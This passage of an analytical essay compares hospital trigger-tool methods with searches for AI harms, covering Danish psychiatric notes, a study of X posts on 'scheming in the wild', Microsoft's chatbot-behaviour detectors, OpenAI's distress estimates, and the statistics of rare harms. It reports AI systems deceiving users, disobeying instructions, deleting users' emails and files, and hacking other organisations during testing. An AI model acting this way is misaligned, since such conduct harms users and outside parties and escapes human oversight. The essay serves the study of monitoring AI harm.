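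Existing laws also assess incidents one at a time. At the peak of one episode, users of the Grok image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues would rate a single image at 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale and the whole episode at 4 or 5. EU rules for banks and other financial firms require them to add up computer failures that share a cause, but SB 53 has no such provision. Adding up incidents may still not be enough to trigger a response. Gomez and colleagues say in one passage that grouping the Grok cases made them severe enough to do so, but in another that neither the images nor the psychological harm reached the required level in any single category.

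Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a companion chatbot. Conversations like these can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. A death like this can make the news, but journalists have little to write about when a user only becomes more isolated or dependent, and the user may not connect the change with the chatbot.

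### The argument for active search

The argument for active search has four premises: reports miss most harms, records of use exist, reviewers can check clues in those records, and the results would change decisions. Different authors support different premises.

Reports could plausibly miss most AI harms, but nobody has established this across AI systems as a whole. Mengesha and colleagues argue that databases capture only a fraction of harms, and in the 2011 hospital comparison staff reported about 1% of the events. Other industries do much better. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. A supporter of searching could reply that a bird strike is hard to overlook, while a person misled by a chatbot may never find out. AI is probably more like hospitals for some types of harm and more like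 aviation for others, and reports alone can't show which.

Records of use exist for AI that runs on company servers. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) explains that an application's developer and the company that hosts the model both receive users' data. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs and five were vague about it. The main exception is models that people download and run on their own computers, which leave no central log. A search would have to exclude these, much as the trigger tool excludes psychiatric patients, so its results would apply only to hosted systems.

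The premise that reviewers can check clues is weaker. A hospital record usually shows what happened to the patient, while a chat log often ends before any harm occurs. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may see its model help with a weapon but not see what follows. Reviewers could instead count something the log does contain. Mengesha and colleagues' question about self-harm does this by counting conversations in which the system responded badly, whether or not the user was hurt. But this is closer to counting errors, which Griffin and Resar deliberately avoided, than to counting injuries.

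Rare harms are even harder to check for. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no harmful conversations about 90% of the time, so reviewers would need software to pick out likely cases first. Sidhu and colleagues warn that such software can produce more alerts than people can review.

Data from reporting systems has sometimes changed decisions. Dixon and Frase describe how New York used its compulsory hospital reports to write new protocols against operating on the wrong patient or body part. Such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, though a fall of eight could easily be chance. Wei and Heim cite a stronger result, in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state officials reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average.

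One objection to searching is that collecting incidents doesn't reduce risk by itself, as Sidhu and colleagues note, and Wei and Heim regard investigation and follow-up in AI as immature. The best response is to decide before the search what action each result would lead to. Stein and colleagues say that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it is tied to standard corrective actions, and the same is probably true of searching.

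### Who may read private conversations

People tell chatbots things they expect to stay private. Stein and colleagues suggest either asking users to donate their conversations or analysing them with methods that hide who wrote them. Donation respects consent, but the people with the most troubling conversations may be the least willing to share them, so the sample would probably understate harm. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies collect only what they need, replace names with codes, and document who can see the data. They also cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. Keeping less data also makes it harder for a company to reconstruct what went wrong.

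The simplest arrangement is for companies to search their own logs, because no outsider has to read them. But Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers, who see nearly all the early signs of trouble, have the least incentive to report them. Stein and colleagues add that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right, and that companies may not want competitors to learn how customers use their products.

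An outside check on the company's results would help, and the EU now has some of the powers needed for one. Under the amended act on EUR-Lex, the EU's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. It can order these providers to retain data and give access to their systems, and it can appoint independent experts. These powers are for enforcing the act, so the Office doesn't have to use them to measure how often people come to harm.

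### Should better reporting come first?

Another view is that AI first needs reporting systems as good as those in other industries, because reporting would be cheaper than searching and would not require anyone to read private conversations. Dixon and Frase want to combine compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people in the field, and reports from the public. Wei and Heim add that different groups need their own channels, and that companies should take reports from users directly. In a European poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency.

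Wei and Heim also suggest separating systems meant for learning from those meant to hold companies to account, because people who expect a fine won't report their own mistakes. The usual model for a learning system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, has no power to punish airlines, and has received over two million reports since 1975. A railway version, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow the aviation example, because AI developers compete fiercely and already hold back technical information.

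Better reporting channels and protection from punishment would help people who know about a harm but hesitate to report it. These measures would do less for harms that nobody recognises, which were the larger problem when the US inspector general studied hospital reporting. It therefore seems unwise to delay searching until reporting is good.

Reports would still be needed alongside searching. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. These incidents were faults in a running service, so the percentage may not apply to cases where users are injured. But it suggests that automated monitoring misses many problems that people notice, even when a company is monitoring its own systems.

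### Who would search what

Abraham and colleagues make the least intrusive proposal, which adapts methods from public health, where officials have to act on incomplete case counts. Analysts would correct the counts in incident databases for late reports, divide them by an estimate of use, and adjust for media attention. A panel of experts would then place each type of harm in one of six phases, ranging from no evidenced occurrence to rare and mitigated.

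The approach works best for self-driving cars, because companies that test them in California must report every collision and the state records the miles driven. For deepfake fraud, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from how many people had bookmarked deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a weak guide to what fraudsters do. They found that statistical models alone could not determine the phase, so they rely on experts. None of these methods can reveal a type of harm that nobody has reported.

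In 2024 Stein and colleagues proposed that governments monitor AI harms, first by watching public channels for evidence and then by requesting data from companies. Model hosts would supply the number of users and the volume of use by sector and region. Application developers would report what people use their products for, such as screening job applicants or therapy. They cite as a precedent a 2017 British law that lets the national statistics office require data from businesses. Most of the company data would measure exposure, which incident counts lack, and a government could collect it without reading any conversations.

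Under the monitoring guidelines of Sidhu and colleagues, companies would monitor each of their own systems from release to retirement, in more detail where the risk is higher. A company would set targets for how quickly it detects incidents, have people review severe alerts, and recalibrate its detectors monthly or quarterly and after each major change. It would also set limits for false alarms and missed incidents and count both. False alarms are easy to count because reviewers see them. To count missed incidents, somebody would have to read a random sample of the conversations that the software had not flagged, a step the guidelines do not mention.

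For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, an idea from finance. Banks expect some fraud, track their losses against a baseline, and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would first agree on categories of harm, then measure each one continuously and report any spike, sustained rise or crossing of a fixed threshold. Without the fixed threshold, a steady level of harm would never trigger a report, however high it was. Gomez and colleagues expect that developers, who hold most of the data, will need to collect it over a long period and probably pool it to establish reliable baselines.

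## Searches for AI harm compared with the hospital method

Several groups have searched records for signs of AI harm instead of waiting for reports. The table compares four of their searches with the Global Trigger Tool.

| Search | Trigger | Who confirmed it | What counted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 53 clues in hospital records | Two reviewers and a physician | Physical injury from care | Patient days |
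| Danish psychiatric notes | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings | Two researchers | Possible worsening of mental illness | Patients known, chatbot use unknown |
| Posts on X | Keywords, plus an image or a chat link | Mostly a language model | Deception or disobedience by an AI system | Unknown |
| Chatbot replies in research datasets | A statistical classifier | A language model | Eight risky behaviours | Number of replies |
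| ChatGPT conversations | Signs of distress | Not published | Distress in the user | Weekly users and messages |

### Psychiatric notes in Denmark

The search closest to the hospital method took place in psychiatry, which the trigger tool excludes. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, a group led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University, searched the records of a Danish regional psychiatric service. The records contained 10,712,856 notes on 53,974 patients from September 2022 to June 2025. ChatGPT came out in the third month of that period.

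The 22 search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, which ChatGPT suggested at the researchers' request. The terms matched 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders.

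About 30% of the patients with a matching note were therefore possible cases, which is a good yield for a trigger. But the word "chatbot" suggests only that somebody used one, so it is weaker evidence of harm than an order for an antidote. Notes on 32 patients described apparently constructive uses, such as relieving loneliness, and notes on 20 described help with practical tasks. The 30% figure is also not the risk of harm for patients who use chatbots, because a psychiatrist has more reason to record that a chatbot encouraged a delusion than that it helped with a job application.

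The researchers also used a looser standard for harm than the trigger tool's. They counted a case if chatbot use might have contributed to a patient's symptoms, and they included patients who had asked a chatbot about methods of suicide. Reviewers who use the trigger tool count a case only if they decide that care did contribute, and they don't count psychological harm. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual cases, so outsiders can't check their judgements.

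The notes do not establish cause, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. Becoming delusional may itself lead someone to use a chatbot more. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. It adds that some patients mention using a chatbot without revealing what they told it. Østergaard nevertheless argues, in Aarhus University's *New research*, that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That seems fair as a warning, since advising caution requires less evidence than estimating how often chatbots do harm.

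The search probably missed many cases, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a German clinic asked 812 psychotherapy outpatients, 245 (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Chatbots appear in the notes of only 0.23% of the Danish patients. The German patients were a different group and answered later, between October 2025 and March 2026, but these differences probably do not explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Even at a tenth of the German rate, about 1,600 of the Danish patients would have consulted a chatbot about their mental health.

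The German clinic also asked patients whether they had used a chatbot in a personal crisis. Of the 121 who had, 82 said it had not helped. One item on a form was enough to identify these patients, and each would be worth a follow-up question, even though an unhelpful answer is not an injury.

Notes that matched the search terms became more common over the period. Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff, so the Danish count is a poor measure even of the trend, the one thing Griffin and Resar thought the hospital tool could measure reliably. The researchers did not read a random sample of the notes that contained no search term, so the sensitivity of the search is unknown.

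### Posts on X

Researchers without access to private records can search what people publish. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for posts on X, formerly Twitter, that showed AI systems deceiving people or acting against their instructions. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the project. The search had four steps:

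1. The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant. It had instructions to keep borderline cases, and it kept 183,420 posts.
3. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
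4. The researchers grouped posts about the same event, mostly with software, which left 698 incidents.

The last step groups posts about the same incident, following the hospital rule that one bleed is one event, however many triggers it sets off. One case of an AI agent deleting a user's emails accounted for 112 posts. The researchers counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although by their own description two were later reports of events already on the list. Errors like this barely change the total of 698 incidents.

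Two experts rated 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' combined ratings, the highest of nine models. Both figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers had picked posts they already considered examples or non-examples, so the set may have contained fewer doubtful cases than the full collection. The model also had an advantage because its ratings were compared with the average of two people's ratings, and averaging removes some of each person's error.

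In a hospital, a physician makes the final decision on every event. Here people reviewed only some of the incidents, mainly those that had high scores or were of special interest, and the model's score alone determined whether the rest counted. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. With a cut-off of 6, the total would have been 182.

Few of the incidents did as much harm as a hospital injury. Most of the damage was to files, code and data, and much of it was recoverable. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also accept that incompetence could explain some of the worst cases, since a system that misunderstands an instruction can delete the wrong files without intending to deceive.

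The researchers report that the AI Incident Database had captured "only a small fraction" of the incidents they found, but give no figure. This supports the suspicion that databases built from news stories miss technical failures. It does not measure the database's sensitivity to harm, because the database's editors might have rejected many of these incidents as too minor. The researchers also don't report how many of the database's incidents their search of X missed.

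The size of a collection also depends on what its editors count as one entry. In September 2026, about six years after the AI Incident Database became public, its front page showed an entry numbered 1697. By then the Centre's continuing project, the Loss of Control Observatory, had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 alone, according to Eastern Eye (2026). The OECD's monitor covers the nearly 700 cases from the original study in a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

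Searching X removes the journalist from the process but still depends on users to notice an incident, recognise that it matters and post about it. Eastern Eye reports that most of the people who did so in 2026 were software developers. Although the search is active, it covers only what users volunteer, so it would rarely find someone who didn't know a chatbot had misled them, or an employee whose company forbids sharing screenshots.

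The trend is also hard to interpret. Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so a general rise in talk about misbehaving AI doesn't fully explain the increase. But post counts don't measure how much people use AI, and several new AI agents came out during those months. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. Since the study had already counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March, the monthly count must have fallen by about half before recovering in July, unless the method changed. Model releases, changes in use or changes in what people post could each cause such swings.

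### Chatbot conversations

A search of conversations doesn't depend on anyone reporting a problem. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors at Microsoft for eight chatbot behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, a human past, a body or emotions. In the other four, it urges the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, offers itself as a replacement for human relationships, promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence, or helps to invade somebody's privacy.

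Their best detector works in two stages. A simple statistical classifier checks every reply for each of the eight behaviours and passes likely cases to a language model, which acts as a judge. The detector flags a reply only if both detect the behaviour. Averaged over the eight behaviours, its precision on human-labelled replies was 0.86, meaning that 86% of its flags were correct, and its recall, or sensitivity, was 0.76. One annotator labelled the replies, which the researchers had chosen to include enough positive cases.

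The first stage makes it practical to search ordinary conversations, where these behaviours are rare. Akpinar and colleagues tried the detector on 10,066 replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with two older OpenAI models. Checking each reply for eight behaviours would have meant about 80,500 questions for the judge. The classifier cut that number by 97.1%, to about 2,300.

The detector flagged 1.5% of the WildChat replies, while the judge working alone flagged 0.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a detector that needs the judge's agreement should not flag many more replies than the judge does. Neither figure shows how common the behaviours are. Where people checked results from the outside datasets, they reviewed only flagged replies, so the researchers could not estimate how many cases the detector missed.

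In hospital terms, the detectors find triggers but do not establish whether harm followed. Akpinar and colleagues deliberately stop there because psychological harm depends on the person and can build up over many conversations. They suggest adding up detections over time. In 705 conversations from a study of delusions, a reply was about 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show a given behaviour if the previous reply had shown it. A reviewer could use such clusters to decide where to look, but the researchers have not yet tested whether the clusters predict harm to users.

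They also warn against routinely having people read users' conversations to check the detector. Avoiding this protects privacy, but it removes the equivalent of the hospital step in which a reviewer decides whether the patient was hurt.

Some developers publish estimates from their own logs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Per 100 million weekly users, that is 70,000 and 150,000 people. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

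These figures have the denominator that incident databases lack. But they count people in distress, many of whom would have been in distress anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. Counting harm would require examining what the chatbot said to them and what happened next. OpenAI reports that a new model gave 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in such conversations. But it gives no starting rate for ordinary use, so readers can't work out how many bad responses remained.

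The estimates are also very sensitive to false alarms. A detector with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag 0.1% of users who showed no signs of psychosis or mania, which is more than the 0.07% that OpenAI reports. The estimate is therefore useful only if the detector is much more specific than that or if OpenAI corrected for its errors, and the company published neither a specificity nor a correction. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

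### The arithmetic of rare harms

The hospital method works with small samples because harm in hospitals is common. At the 33.2% rate found in the 2011 comparison, 20 records contain about seven harmed patients. Finding a harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 takes a far larger sample.

The sample needed to find at least one case follows from the chance of finding none. If a share *p* of conversations are harmful, a random sample of *n* conversations contains no harmful ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, that probability has to fall to 5%:

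(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

With *p* at one in 10,000, *n* is about 30,000. A reviewer who spent one minute on each conversation would need 500 hours and could easily find only one case. The reviewer would need 70,000 conversations to expect seven cases, the number in the hospital sample.

Software can reduce how much people have to read, but it creates false alarms. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity screens a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It finds 90 of them, and the number of false alarms depends on its specificity.

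| Specificity | Harmful conversations found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 99.99% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Even at 99%, the detector is useful because reviewers would find one harmful conversation in about every 112 flagged, compared with one in 10,000 without it. But the share of flags that are correct depends on how common the harm is, so the 86% precision of Microsoft's detector on its labelled replies would not carry over to a much rarer behaviour.

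The people who check the flags also make mistakes. If they were only as accurate as the North Carolina hospital teams (49% sensitivity, 94% specificity), then with a detector at 99% specificity they would confirm about 44 of the 90 true cases and about 600 false alarms. They would report about 644 harmful conversations when there were 100. The same error rates distort a hospital's estimate far less, because harm there is common. Searches for rare harms therefore need much stricter confirmation than the trigger tool does, perhaps with several independent reviewers for each case.

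Finding out what the detector misses is even harder. In this example, it misses 10 harmful conversations among the about 990,000 that it does not flag. A random sample of those would need nearly 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including even one of the 10. A company could instead plant known examples and see how many the detector finds, but that would measure its sensitivity only to harms that somebody had thought of.

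### Harms that have not happened yet

The same formula limits what reviewers can conclude when they find no harm. If they check *n* randomly chosen conversations and would have recognised any harm, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After a search of a million conversations, the rate could still be up to three in a million, or 3,000 cases a year on a service with a billion conversations a year. That might be tolerable if the harm were a brief upset, but even one catastrophe would be too many. The upper bound also applies only to the system as people used it during the search, so it may not hold for a new model or for one with access to more powerful tools.

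Researchers can look for lesser events that might come before a catastrophe. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, but they found AI systems ignoring direct instructions and lying to users. They compare counting such events to reporting near misses in aviation. But to estimate the probability of catastrophe from these counts, researchers would need to know how often such events lead to one, and there are no catastrophes from which to calculate that rate. The comparison with hospitals is also discouraging, because most hospital errors injure nobody.

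A search can still uncover a dangerous fault without measuring a rate. In mid-2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the affected companies had known about the incidents, so passive reporting had found none of them. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, but the runs were tests, so the figure doesn't show how often such incidents happen in ordinary use. A developer would want to fix the fault whatever the rate.

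Anthropic already had the records but began the review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Outsiders usually learn of such events only if a company looks for them and publishes what it finds. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which relies mostly on public reporting, acknowledges that companies may have missed or not disclosed much more severe incidents.
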